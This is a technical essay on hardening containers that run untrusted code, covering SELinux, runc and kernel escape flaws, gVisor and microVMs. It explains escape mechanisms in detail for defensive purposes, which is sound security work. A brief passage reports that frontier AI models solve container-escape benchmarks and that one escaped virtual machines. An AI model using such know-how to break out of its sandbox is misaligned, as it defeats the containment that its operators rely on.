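The main objection to SELinux is that people can't write or check its policies reliably. *Policy Description Language for Authorization Using Logic-Based Programming* (Hashimoto, Tsuii and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a 2010 paper, puts the simplified default policy of that time at nearly 40,000 lines of access rules. Each line is simple, but the paper argues that the combined effect of all the lines is hard to judge.

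The usability study supports the objection:

| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with an enforced policy for the browser | 23% | 66% | 90% |
| Participants with an enforced policy for the game | 22% | 71% | 82% |
| Enforced browser policies that let the browser run | 43% | 56% | 97% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Average time in minutes | 45 | 29 | 40 |

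Only seven participants produced an enforced SELinux policy for Opera, and the browser didn't start under four of those policies. Three others wrote a policy but left it in permissive mode, perhaps without realising it. Seven virtual machines froze at start-up, apparently because of the participants' own rules.

The numbers warrant some caution. The researchers were comparing their own system with two existing ones, although they hid this from the participants. The SELinux figures come from only 31 people for the browser and nine for the game, partly because a conflict with an existing rule kept 22 people from creating a policy for the game. The participants used the tools of Fedora 11, from 2009, and had about an hour for each system. Udica, released a decade later, removes several of the steps at which they failed, such as writing the first rules and switching the policy to enforcing mode.

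A simpler rule language doesn't remove the difficulty either. Most people find AppArmor's path-based rules easier to read, but the participants still approved the Trojan horse's requests. The difficulty isn't limited to beginners. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) asked seven developers with seccomp experience to sandbox the same application and got seven different solutions.

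The objection is strongest against writing a policy for a whole system, or for a browser with hundreds of legitimate needs. The analyst's module has about six lines after editing and builds on a widely used template. A mistake in it would most likely leave the script with roughly the access of `container_t`, which the analyst would have accepted anyway. The greater risk comes later, when the script stops with an error and somebody is tempted to add whatever rules `audit2allow` generates.

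### Can software write or check the policy?

Automatic generation has advanced further for seccomp and capabilities than for SELinux. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs a container many times, with different Docker options and workloads, and records which system calls and capabilities it uses. A single run misses too many of them. For example, the Redis database needs two extra system calls when started with Docker's `--init` option, and a profile without them stops the container from starting.

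The researchers used 167 official images from Docker Hub. In the 15 that benefited most, varying the options revealed 11% more system calls, and varying the workloads revealed 22% more. Some calls appear only occasionally, so BEACON scores each possible policy E, meaning a set of permitted calls and capabilities, in two ways:

security(E) = 1 − (highest severity of a known flaw linked to anything in E) / 10

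functionality(E) = (tested environments that need nothing outside E) / (all tested environments)

If the worst flaw linked to a permitted call has a severity of 7.8, the security score is 0.22. An operator sets a minimum for each score, and BEACON looks for a policy that meets both. Across 45 known vulnerabilities, its policies protected 87% of containers on average, compared with 60% for tools that only analyse a program's code. Undiscovered flaws have no severity rating, so they don't affect the security score.

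BEACON assumes that the image is clean and that no attack happens during the recording. These assumptions suit a cloud provider running well-known databases, but the analyst can't make them about the stranger's script. Kang and colleagues left SELinux and AppArmor for future work because those systems need labels or policies specific to each installation.

Other researchers have tried to find mistakes in existing SELinux policies. In *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis*, Jain, Sum and colleagues (2025) turned rules into a graph of processes and objects, and trained models to classify each rule as harmless or as one of ten kinds of violation. The best model was right 95% of the time.

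The test used 455 invented rules, modelled on the policies of Fedora and Ubuntu, each written to show one clear property. In an earlier version with 16 categories, the models found at most a quarter of the cases in which a system process lacked access to a file it needed. The higher score came after the researchers merged several categories like this one. They haven't measured how the method performs on a full production policy or how much computing it would need there. Such a model also can't determine that the analyst's script shouldn't have network access, so somebody still has to decide that before the policy is written.

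## Does SELinux stop container escapes?

Whether SELinux stops a container escape depends mostly on where the flaw is. If a process escapes through a careless setting or a bug in the container runtime, it usually still has the type `container_t`, so SELinux blocks its access to most of the host's files. SELinux helps much less if the runtime fails to apply that type, or if the runtime itself does the damage. It can help against a kernel flaw only by denying access to the faulty part of the kernel before the flaw is exploited.

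### Mistakes in the configuration

An attacker doesn't need a bug if the operator has given the container access to the host. Suppose a colleague runs the analyst's image as root, with the host's whole file system mounted at `/host`. The script wouldn't need to escape the container to look for the analyst's private keys, but SELinux would still deny access to them, as it would after an escape. The policy normally also stops `container_t` processes from connecting to the Docker daemon's socket, which would otherwise give the script root on the host.

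But the colleague sees only "Permission denied" and may work around it by restarting the container with `--privileged` or `--security-opt label=disable`, which removes this protection.

Adding a single capability, such as NET_ADMIN for network administration, is a less obvious mistake. The container keeps its SELinux label, but the script can reach more kernel code, and SELinux protects least against kernel bugs.

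### Two runc flaws that SELinux contained

`docker exec` starts another process in a running container. CVE-2016-9962, made public in January 2017, let the container's main process trace the new process while runc was still setting it up. If the new process had host files or network connections open, a hostile main process running as root could take them over.

SELinux didn't prevent the tracing, because runc gives the new process the same label as the rest of the container. It did limit what an attacker could do afterwards. Red Hat simulated an attack by passing an open file from an administrator's home directory to a process in `container_t`. The file kept its own label, so the kernel refused the write even though the file was already open. A captured network connection would have been useless too, because it has the label of the unconfined process that opened it. Red Hat still told users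 to patch, since some information could leak.

Red Hat's *CVE-2016-9962* goes further and says that SELinux mitigates the dangers of "even privileged containers". An engineer explains in Red Hat's *CVE-2016-9962 docker* (2017) that standard containers lacked the capability for tracing, so the flaw mattered only for containers with extra privileges. A container with only that capability added still runs in `container_t`, and SELinux protects the host from it. But a container started with Docker's `--privileged` flag runs without SELinux confinement, so the statement can't apply to it.

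CVE-2019-5736, disclosed in February 2019, let a malicious container running as root overwrite the runc program on the host. The next time the host used runc, it would run the attacker's code as root.

On Red Hat's systems, the runc program has the type `container_runtime_exec_t`. Processes in `container_t` can write to ordinary files only if they have the type `container_file_t`, so the attempt to overwrite runc failed, even though no one had written a rule for this attack. Red Hat's *runc* says that SELinux in its default enforcing mode "completely prevents" exploitation. Red Hat has an interest in saying so, but anyone can check that the policy has no rule allowing the write.

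SELinux stopped the attack only where the container had the right label. An early report on a security mailing list said that containers ran in `container_runtime_t`, where SELinux would not have helped. Dan Walsh, who wrote the container policy, replied on Red Hat's blog that the tester had used a Docker package with SELinux support turned off. Docker's community edition also had it off by default and was vulnerable. Whether the attack succeeded on a given host could therefore depend on one Docker daemon option.

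Simpler precautions also protected runc. Root owns the runc program, so a container running as an ordinary user couldn't overwrite it, and neither could a container whose root user was mapped to an ordinary user on the host. One Red Hat system was unaffected because it kept runc on a read-only file system.

### The three runc flaws of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three flaws that each allowed a full container escape. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) describes their common cause. While runc sets up a container, it works as root on a file tree that a hostile image can influence, so an attacker could make it act on the wrong file under `/proc`. Some of those files are kernel settings that apply to the entire machine. Writing to one can make the host run a program outside the container with full rights, and writing to another can crash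 the host.

This table shows the effect of each protection according to the advisory. "Not listed" means the advisory doesn't name it as a protection against that flaw.

| | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step that went wrong in runc | Hiding sensitive kernel files | Setting up the container's console | Writing security labels and kernel settings |
| Default AppArmor profile | Helps | Doesn't help | Doesn't stop the full attack |
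| Default SELinux policy | Doesn't help | Helps | Doesn't stop the full attack |
| User namespace that excludes the host's root | Helps | Helps | Not listed |
| Non-root user, with set-user-ID programs disabled | Helps | Helps | Not listed |
| Rootless containers | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Blocks most of the writes |
| Affected versions of runc | All | 1.0.0-rc3 and later | All |

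Rootless containers should also resist CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, because they run in a user namespace that doesn't include the host's root.

AppArmor and SELinux gave opposite results for those two flaws because AppArmor identifies files by path and SELinux by label. In CVE-2025-31133, runc was supposed to hide a kernel file by mounting the empty device `/dev/null` over it, but could mount a writable kernel file instead. It then gave the mount the container's label, so SELinux allowed the container to use it. Docker's AppArmor profile forbids unexpected writes to the hidden paths, so it blocked the attack. In a milder variant, runc skipped the hiding step without reporting an error, which let a container read files such as `/proc/kcore`.

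In CVE-2025-52565, a kernel file could end up at `/dev/console`, the path of the container's terminal. runc didn't change the file's label, so `container_t` still couldn't write to it. The AppArmor profile has to allow access to `/dev/console` because ordinary programs use it. A custom profile could block that path but might break those programs.

CVE-2025-52881 could let an attacker bypass both SELinux and AppArmor. To confine a container, runc writes the SELinux label or the AppArmor profile's name to a file under `/proc`, and the kernel applies it to the next program runc executes. An attacker could redirect this write to a harmless file, so the container would start without its proper confinement and lose the protection SELinux or AppArmor gave against the other two flaws.

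In the full version of the attack, runc's write goes to a dangerous kernel setting instead. Because runc, a trusted program with root privileges, makes the write, the label of the stranger's script has no effect. Sarai thought that runc's own SELinux domain might restrict the weaker version, but probably not the host crash or the full escape. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881* repeats that neither system can stop the full attack.

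Red Hat's *RHSA-2019:4074* (2019) reported a similar bypass of AppArmor and SELinux, in which a malicious image placed a volume at `/proc`. The fix for that bypass made runc check that it was writing the label to a real `/proc` file, but not that it was the correct one. Sarai says the maintainers knew about the remaining gap, had discussed it at conferences, and were working on a more thorough fix when someone reported the newer flaw.

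All three attacks need a container with specially arranged mounts. According to the advisory, nobody can exploit them on a machine that doesn't run untrusted images. Building an image from an untrusted Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building it, also exposes the machine, because the build steps can request mounts.

The analyst runs the script as user 1500 with `no-new-privileges`. Those two settings protect against CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, but they apply to `docker run`. If the stranger also supplies a Dockerfile, the attack could happen while the analyst is building the image, before the settings take effect. The analyst would be safer writing the Dockerfile and copying in only the script.

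The fixes took more than 20 patches, and Docker included them in version 28.5.2 on the day of the announcement. The maintainers also contacted the developers of other container runtimes and found that crun and youki had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, don't treat such escapes as security bugs because they consider any container without a user namespace insecure.

### Flaws in Docker's own engine

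The Docker daemon runs as root in a domain that SELinux leaves unconfined, and it keeps handling a container's files after the container starts. Docker's 2026 release notes list several flaws in how it does this. Version 29.5.1, released on 18 May, fixed three in `docker cp`, the command that copies files into and out of containers. In one, the engine looked for a decompression program inside the container's file system and ran it as root on the host, so a malicious image could supply its own program under the expected name.

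The other two let a container create files anywhere on the host, or redirect a mount there, by changing a path after the engine checks it but before the engine uses it. SELinux probably wouldn't have done much to stop any of the three, because the daemon carries out the operation. The analyst's script writes its results directly to `/srv/out`, so the analyst doesn't need `docker cp`.

Docker 29.6.1, released on 26 June, fixed a flaw in image building. Docker lets an image act as a custom "frontend", which interprets the build instructions. A malicious frontend could start a build container without seccomp and AppArmor, even if the user hadn't allowed it. The usual limits on capabilities still applied. Prompt updates and rootless mode protect against flaws like this in trusted software better than a stricter policy for the script does.

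### How 88 exploits fared in containers

For kernel flaws, the broadest test is several years old. Lin, Lei and colleagues, in *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), tried published exploits against Docker containers with default settings. In October 2017, they took the latest 100 Linux exploits from each of four categories in a public database. They judged that 223 of these 400 might work against containers. Dropping 41 that failed even on ordinary Linux, along with many near-duplicates, left 88.

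The researchers tested application exploits by putting the application in a container and attacking it from outside. They ran kernel exploits inside a container.

| Result of the attack | Worked on ordinary Linux | Worked with a container |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Remote control of a program | 31 | 31 |
| Denial of service | 15 | 11 |
| Privilege escalation | 37 | 4 |
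| All exploits | 88 | 50 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals because some exploits had two results.

The overall success rate of 57% overstates how poorly containers performed, because most of the successful exploits took over or crashed a program inside its container, which a container isn't meant to prevent. Five of the denial-of-service attacks failed once the researchers limited memory and processor time. The relevant category for escapes is privilege escalation, where only 4 of 37 exploits succeeded.

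Lin and colleagues found that capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control together blocked 86% of the 37 privilege escalation exploits. Namespaces and control groups blocked 22%, including some that the other mechanisms also blocked. Capabilities were usually the mechanism that stopped an exploit. Many exploits turned an ordinary process into root, but root in a default container has only 14 capabilities, so Lin and colleagues didn't count that as a successful escalation.

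SELinux and AppArmor mainly stopped exploits that had to mount a file system. Docker's seccomp filter also blocks mounting, and one such exploit worked only after the researchers had loosened both protections. The study counts SELinux and AppArmor as one mechanism, so it doesn't show what SELinux would have stopped alone. It gives little evidence that either one stopped kernel exploits that the other protections would have let through.

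Adding the NET_ADMIN capability let seven more exploits succeed, for a total of 11 out of 37. Operators sometimes add this capability, for example to let a container configure a firewall. All 11 exploits corrupted kernel memory and then made the kernel grant them full root rights. The researchers built a kernel check for that last step, and it stopped all 11 with negligible loss of speed. An exploit that gained its rights in another way might still get past the check.

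The exact percentages no longer mean much because the tests used exploits from 2016 and 2017 and Docker 17.09. But exploiting kernel flaws from 2026 also depends on what the container can reach.

### Copy Fail and the kernel's cryptographic sockets

On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, a flaw in a part of Linux that lets programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions. Programs reach it through an AF_ALG socket, which works like a network socket but connects to the kernel instead of another machine. According to *Copy Fail Mitigation*, the flaw affects kernels from version 4.14 up to those of April 2026. The fix undoes a 2017 optimisation.

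Copy Fail lets an ordinary user with read-only access to a file change the file's copy in the page cache, which the kernel keeps in memory. The file on the disk stays the same, but every process that reads it gets the altered version for as long as the copy remains in memory. Docker (2026) explains that an attacker in a container could alter a set-user-ID program and become root there. The whole machine shares one page cache, so the change also reaches the host and any other container that uses the same file. Containers built on the same base image often share many files.

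File labels didn't prevent this attack. SELinux checks whether a process may open a file and whether it may write to it, but the process only had to open the file for reading, which the policy allowed. Faulty kernel code then changed the cached copy. The labels could still limit which files the attacker could read, and therefore alter.

The analyst's hardened command would have given partial protection. `no-new-privileges` would have prevented an altered set-user-ID program from making the script root. Neither `--network none` nor dropping all capabilities would have helped, because the exploit uses an AF_ALG socket, which needs no network, and requires no capabilities. The script could still have changed files that other containers were using.

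### Why the defaults allowed it

Nearly every networked program needs the `socket` call, so Docker's seccomp profile permits it. The profile placed few limits on the call's arguments. It blocked `socket` for one unusual address family, AF_VSOCK, which connects virtual machines with their host, but not for AF_ALG.

SELinux has a separate object class for these sockets, `alg_socket`, so a policy can control them separately from other sockets. The standard container policy deliberately allowed them, through an older change by Walsh titled *Allow containers to create all socket classes*. That rule suits a policy that has to work for any image, but it gives every container access to kernel code that most never use. This is probably why the container in Feistel Party's test could use AF_ALG before the deny rule took effect.

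In a test on Debian, SELinux's protection depended on the user's domain. *Copy Fail on Debian and SE Linux* (2026) reports running the exploit on a vulnerable kernel with SELinux on. The kernel blocked socket creation for a user in the confined domain `user_t`, which stopped the exploit, but the exploit produced a root shell for a user with Debian's default login, which is unconfined. The post's list of domains that could create these sockets doesn't include `container_t`, so Debian's policy was probably stricter about the sockets than the one Feistel Party tested.

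### Docker's two fixes

The exploit became public before many Linux distributions had released fixed kernels. Docker's engineers could stop containers from reaching the faulty code, even though they couldn't fix the kernel itself.

Docker first tried to block AF_ALG sockets in version 29.4.2, released on 1 May. The new seccomp profile refused `socket` calls that would create them, but programs can also create sockets through the older `socketcall`, whose arguments seccomp can't inspect. Docker couldn't block only the AF_ALG uses of `socketcall`, so it blocked the call entirely.

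The update cut off the network for many 32-bit programs, including the game server tool SteamCMD and some programs running under Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux. Older versions of the standard C library for 32-bit Intel processors use `socketcall` for all network operations, and so does every program that the Go compiler builds for those processors. The engineers had wrongly assumed that few programs still needed the call, because Linux had offered 32-bit programs a direct replacement since version 4.3.

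Docker couldn't solve this by allowing `socketcall` only in 32-bit containers, because any process on an ordinary 64-bit Intel or AMD machine can switch to the 32-bit interface and make the call. Docker offered an alternative profile that permitted `socketcall`, but warned that containers using it remained vulnerable to the exploit. It also warned users not to turn seccomp off.

Version 29.4.3, released on 6 May, allowed `socketcall` again, so the 32-bit programs worked, and moved the AF_ALG block to AppArmor and SELinux. The kernel calls these modules when it creates a socket, whichever system call is used. By then it has read the socket family from memory, so a rule can block AF_ALG sockets without affecting others.

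The AppArmor version is one line in Docker's default profile:

```
deny network alg,
```

For SELinux, Docker supplied a small policy module that stops all container domains from creating `alg_socket` objects. Docker also kept the seccomp rule for `socket`, which still helps on machines without AppArmor or SELinux, although an attacker there can get around it through `socketcall`.

Installing the update isn't enough to protect a host with the new rules. On an SELinux system, an administrator has to make sure the module is loaded, which `semodule` can do, and the daemon has to run with `--selinux-enabled`, which is off by default. Before version 29.4.3, restarting the daemon didn't update the default AppArmor profile, so a machine could keep using the old one until it rebooted.

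Docker used the same approach again in version 29.8.0, on 3 September. Its seccomp profile had stopped containers from creating AF_VSOCK sockets with `socket`, but they could still create them with `socketcall` and contact virtual machines on the host. New AppArmor and SELinux rules blocked that method.

### Did container-selinux change?

Docker's module is separate from container-selinux, the policy package that Podman and other engines also use. Public update notices don't show that container-selinux removed the permission after Copy Fail.

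Fedora's *container-selinux-2.249.0-1.fc43* (2026), for a version from 1 June, says only that it contains the new upstream release. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:47905* (2026), from 29 July, delivers version 2.246.0 for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.0. It lists a repair to the crun runtime and a correction for denials involving systemd, and doesn't mention AF_ALG. A change may have gone into some version without appearing in these notices, so an administrator should look at the policy on the machine:

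```
sesearch -A -s container_t -c alg_socket -p create
```

If this command prints a rule, containers in `container_t` can create the sockets; otherwise, the policy denies them. The analyst's script has its own type, `analysis_script.process`, so the analyst should search for that too. The result matters even on a machine with a patched kernel, because another flaw may be found in the same code.

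Feistel Party found another way to do this without editing the policy. The service manager systemd can forbid a service from using chosen socket families, and the restriction also applied to a Podman container that the service started.

### Once the kernel is corrupted

SELinux can block an attacker's access to a kernel interface, as the AF_ALG rules do. It isn't reliable once an attacker has corrupted the kernel, because the kernel also contains the policy and the code that enforces it. An exploit that can write freely to kernel memory, as the 11 exploits in the 2018 study could, can gain root privileges or turn off SELinux's checks.

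SELinux protects less completely against Copy Fail, which changes the contents of files. A script that used it to become root inside its container would still run in `container_t`, and SELinux would still block its access to the analyst's private keys. But if the script altered a shared program, a privileged monitoring container built on the same base image might later run that program. The attacker's code would then run with the monitoring container's label and rights, without breaking any SELinux rule.

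SELinux can also have bugs. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-46104* (2026) describes one in its socket checks on systems that run several security modules together. SELinux could read another module's data and base its check on meaningless values. BellSoft rates the bug as moderate, at 5.5 out of 10, and doesn't describe an escape.

By 8 May, nine days after Copy Fail's disclosure, security researchers were discussing Dirty Frag, another kernel flaw that lets an ordinary Linux user become root. On the mailing list, Shepherd (2026, *Dirty Frag*) replied to Greg Dahlman's proposal for a system-wide file listing the socket families a machine may use. Dahlman argued that most people need only about five. Such a list would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access, whereas Docker's rules name dangerous families one by one after someone finds a flaw.

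Dirty Clone, from June, shows a limit of that approach. The exploit needs network administration rights inside a user namespace. *Dirty Clone and SE Linux* (2026) found that the policy stopped a confined desktop user but gave the necessary permission to `container_t` and several other container domains. The post concludes that some container setups will probably allow the exploit, and predicts many more exploits of this kind. In a default Docker container, the seccomp filter prevents a process from creating a user namespace, so seccomp is probably a better barrier here than SELinux. Removing the permission from the policy would be harder than removing AF_ALG, because some containers need the permission for ordinary work.

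Kernel flaws are also so numerous that it is difficult to keep up by blocking the affected interfaces. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports a count by the security company Depthfirst of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. Most are not container escapes, since the kernel's developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect security, but some do allow escapes. Depthfirst disclosed one in August, CVE-2026-80521, and said weeks later that the latest Ubuntu release still had no fix.

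AI systems now find many of these bugs. One built by the company XBOW discovered that a process with NET_ADMIN could become root through a bug in code written for IBM mainframes, which recent kernels also run on ordinary computers. Human reviewers had paid little attention to this code. Both companies sell AI-based security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the bugs are real. The 2018 study had also already found that adding the NET_ADMIN capability is risky.

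An SELinux rule can still provide protection until the kernel is fixed. Docker shipped its first restriction two days after Copy Fail was disclosed, while Ubuntu's kernel still had no fix after four weeks. But writing the rule requires knowing which interface is faulty. Removing unneeded interfaces beforehand, or running the code on a separate kernel, helps against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

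## When does untrusted code need its own kernel?

Untrusted code needs its own kernel when the operator can't accept the risk that one unknown flaw in the host's kernel could let an attacker take over the whole machine. Hardening a container closes some routes to such a flaw, but the code still sends its system calls to the same kernel that protects any keys stored on the host.

The two main ways to avoid this are gVisor and microVMs. gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the script's system calls itself. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and runs its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel.

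AI models have made the choice more pressing. In 2026, frontier models began solving nearly all of a public benchmark of container escapes. A model specialised in cybersecurity also escaped from ordinary virtual machines, so a separate kernel doesn't guarantee containment either.

### How gVisor works

gVisor, which Google develops, replaces runc with its own runtime, runsc. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. When the script makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry carries it out.

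The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some things, such as memory and files, but it runs behind a strict seccomp filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, found that this filter allows 84 system calls, whereas Docker's default profile allows 361 unconditionally. An attacker usually needs two flaws, one to take over the Sentry and another to escape from its process to the host. Many Linux bugs don't apply to gVisor because the Sentry doesn't implement the faulty feature, which is largely why Copy Fail didn't affect it.

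For the same reason, some programs don't work. A program that needs io_uring, for example, gets an error.

After installing gVisor and registering it with Docker, the analyst can use it by adding `--runtime runsc` to the hardened command.

### How microVMs work

A virtual machine uses special processor features to run its own kernel in a separate region of memory. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), starts the machine and imitates the devices it needs, such as a disk and a network card. Even if the script takes over the guest kernel, it must still exploit a flaw in the VMM or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, to reach the host.

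Docker explains that microVMs start faster than traditional virtual machines because they leave out most emulated hardware and skip the usual firmware. Firecracker, which Amazon released as open source in 2018, is a virtual machine monitor (VMM) for microVMs. Kata Containers is a container runtime that accepts ordinary container images and starts a virtual machine for each container or pod, using Firecracker, QEMU or another VMM.

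Podman can also run a container as a microVM, through a runtime called krun:

```
podman run --runtime=krun --rm -it fedora:44 /bin/bash
```

Fedora Magazine warns that krun's default memory may be too small and that the microVM starts as root regardless of the user named in the image. The analyst would have to switch users inside it.

Running `uname -r` in the sandbox shows which kernel the code is using. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the command printed `4.19.0-gvisor` in gVisor and `6.1.158` in a Firecracker microVM. In an ordinary container it printed `6.8.0-100-generic`, the same as on the host.

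### Following one file read

Suppose the script opens `/srv/data/sales.csv` and reads it.

When a script in an ordinary container reads a file, its `open` and `read` calls go straight to the host's kernel, which checks permissions and SELinux policy and copies the data into the script's memory. The script chooses the arguments of both calls, so it can try to trigger any bug in the kernel code that handles them.

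With gVisor, the call goes to the Sentry, which looks up the path in its own table of mounts and checks the permissions. The file is on the host, so the Sentry makes its own request to the host's kernel, which checks whether the gVisor process may read the file. The Sentry receives the data and passes it to the script. The host's kernel receives only the Sentry's own requests.

With Kata Containers, the call goes to the guest kernel. Because `/srv/data` is on virtiofs, a file system for sharing host directories with virtual machines, the guest kernel sends a request to virtiofsd, a helper program on the host. When virtiofsd opens the real file, the host's kernel checks whether virtiofsd has access. The data returns through memory that the host and the guest share.

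Firecracker normally gives the guest a virtual disk instead of a shared directory, so the analyst would copy the data into a disk image. The guest kernel would then request blocks by number, and Firecracker would read them from the image.

In all three cases the script gets the sales data and can send it to a server if it has network access. A separate kernel protects the host, but it doesn't solve Lampson's confinement problem.

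### What SELinux still does on the host

The VMM is an ordinary process on the host, so an attacker who takes it over gets that process's rights, which SELinux can limit.

Dan Walsh explains on Red Hat's blog how this works for Kata. The host's kernel can't label the script's processes, which exist only inside the guest, but it can label QEMU and virtiofsd. `container_t` is too strict for both programs, because QEMU needs to use network tunnelling devices and create files in `/run`, and virtiofsd needs to mount file systems. Walsh therefore wrote a separate type, `container_kvm_t`, instead of loosening `container_t`.

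Each virtual machine also gets its own pair of categories. The shared files keep the type `container_file_t`, so `/srv/out` needs the same label as before. If the script broke out of the guest through a bug in QEMU, its code would run on the host with a label like this:

```
system_u:system_r:container_kvm_t:s0:c147,c266
```

The SELinux policy should still keep the untrusted code away from the analyst's private keys and other containers' private files. A flaw in KVM itself would be worse, because KVM is part of the kernel that enforces the policy.

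Kata originally tried to apply the SELinux label inside the virtual machine, but most guests don't have SELinux enabled. Walsh had the project apply it to QEMU on the host instead. Podman and CRI-O, a container engine for Kubernetes, can select `container_kvm_t` automatically. With any engine, the analyst can check QEMU's label by running `ps -eZ | grep qemu`.

gVisor works less well with SELinux. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in its source code that runsc discards the SELinux label that the container engine requests. The analyst's custom type, `analysis_script.process`, would therefore have no effect, and the Sentry would probably stay in the unconfined domain of the program that started it.

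### How five sandboxes compare

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products that run AI-written code: three based on microVMs, gVisor itself, and Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. They took six measurements of each:

- how much of the kernel the code can reach
- what it can learn about the host
- which extra protections an operator can add
- which vulnerabilities researchers have published
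- how quickly fixes reach users
- how thoroughly developers fuzz the software, which means feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs

This table gives some of the main results as of May 2026:

| Product (engine) | Risky kernel features reachable, out of 14 | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Published flaws in two years | Engine updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 2, both escape-related | None for 399 days if self-hosted |
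| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 2, one escape-related | None for 471 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Every 1–3 months |
| gVisor (runsc) | 5 | 2 | 3, none escape-related | Continuous |
| Daytona (runc) | 11 | 10 | 4, all escape-related | Current |

The count of reachable features includes those in both guest and host kernels. microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but code in microsandbox mostly reaches those features in the guest kernel, whereas code in Daytona reaches them in the host's. The count for arrakis includes access to KVM from inside the guest, so code there could start further virtual machines, which exposes more of the host's virtualisation code.

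While a Python program loaded two data-analysis libraries, arrakis made 8 different system calls to the host, e2b 13, microsandbox 25, gVisor 41 and Daytona 62. These counts are a better guide to the host's exposure, but they cover only normal operation. An attacker who controls the VMM can try other calls unless a filter blocks them. Firecracker's filter allows 55 calls, but microsandbox had no filter.

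Daytona's results are weak evidence about the analyst's hardened container because Daytona starts every container in privileged mode, and its operators can't change this without editing the source code. Its ten leaks, including the host's disk serial numbers, do show how much an ordinary container can reveal about the machine.

#### Patch delay

The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. The long delays came from the products built on these engines. arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including one from at least 90 days earlier that fixed a critical leak. Self-hosted e2b still lacked the fix for a serious Firecracker flaw 44 days after the fix came out.

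gVisor's developers fix flaws first and publish them later. For four recent flaws, users who kept up with releases had the fix between 165 and 458 days before the announcement. Daytona has the weakest boundary of the five but was up to date, because its standard installation gets runc from Docker's own packages. An operator who chooses a microVM has to keep the VMM, the guest kernel and the host's kernel up to date.

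#### Fuzzing

Among the five engines, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzzing programs, but its automatic checks compiled them and never ran them. One of the 18 covered the disk code in which an outside researcher later found an escape-related flaw by hand. runc had two narrow fuzzing programs. The public code of Firecracker and libkrun had none, though Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker privately.

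This makes libkrun's record of zero published flaws hard to interpret, since there is little sign that anyone has looked for them. Firecracker's record changed in 2026, when its developers published two escape-related flaws within months, though neither came with a demonstrated takeover of a host. Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities, far more than all five engines together.

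#### Limits of the comparison

Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't attack the sandboxes, so their results describe exposure and maintenance and can't show which product would withstand a skilled attacker. They used one Ubuntu server with default settings and couldn't test SELinux because the server used AppArmor. They also assumed a single operator running code on its own machine, which leaves out leaks through processor timing and attacks between customers who share a server. The update delays may have changed since May.

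### Start-up time, memory and speed

Most published start-up figures come from developers and vendors, who measure under their own conditions. According to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, the Firecracker project reports a start-up time under 125 milliseconds, less than 5 MiB of memory overhead per microVM, and up to 150 new microVMs per second on one host. The 5 MiB doesn't include the memory used by the guest kernel and its programs. Northflank, which sells hosting on Kata, puts Kata's start-up time at roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds.

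These delays hardly matter for an analysis that runs for ten minutes, but they add up when a service starts a new sandbox for every short calculation.

How much a sandbox slows code down depends on what the code does. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles most system calls at close to normal speed, and most of the slowdown comes from using disks, shared files and the network. gVisor adds work to every system call, so it slows programs that make many small requests much more than programs that mostly compute.

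Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents on programming tasks. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, by three of its engineers (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026), compares gVisor with runc on 74,379 test cases. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor and 86.78% under runc. After Tencent fixed some problems, gVisor's rate rose to 86.91%. Most of the remaining failures also occurred under runc and had causes such as faulty tests.

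One of the bugs they fixed made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. In another failure, two steps of a build sometimes interfered with each other. gVisor's slower system calls made this more likely, although it also happened in five of seven runs under runc. Running the steps separately solved the problem.

The tests measured whether programs gave the right results, not how fast they ran. Tan and colleagues say that gVisor starts faster and uses fewer resources than microVMs, but they give no figures. They also preferred gVisor because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need physical servers. However, some cloud providers allow virtual machines to run inside other virtual machines.

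### Why Docker put agents in microVMs

In April 2026, Docker launched Docker Sandboxes, a separate product for AI coding agents. It gives each agent a microVM with its own Linux kernel and Docker Engine. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, said in Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand".

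The most specific reason to give untrusted code its own kernel is that coding agents often need Docker themselves, to build images or start a test database. An agent in a container would need either the host's Docker socket or a second Docker daemon, which normally requires `--privileged`. Both options undo the container's protection. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues that running a private daemon inside a virtual machine avoids both problems.

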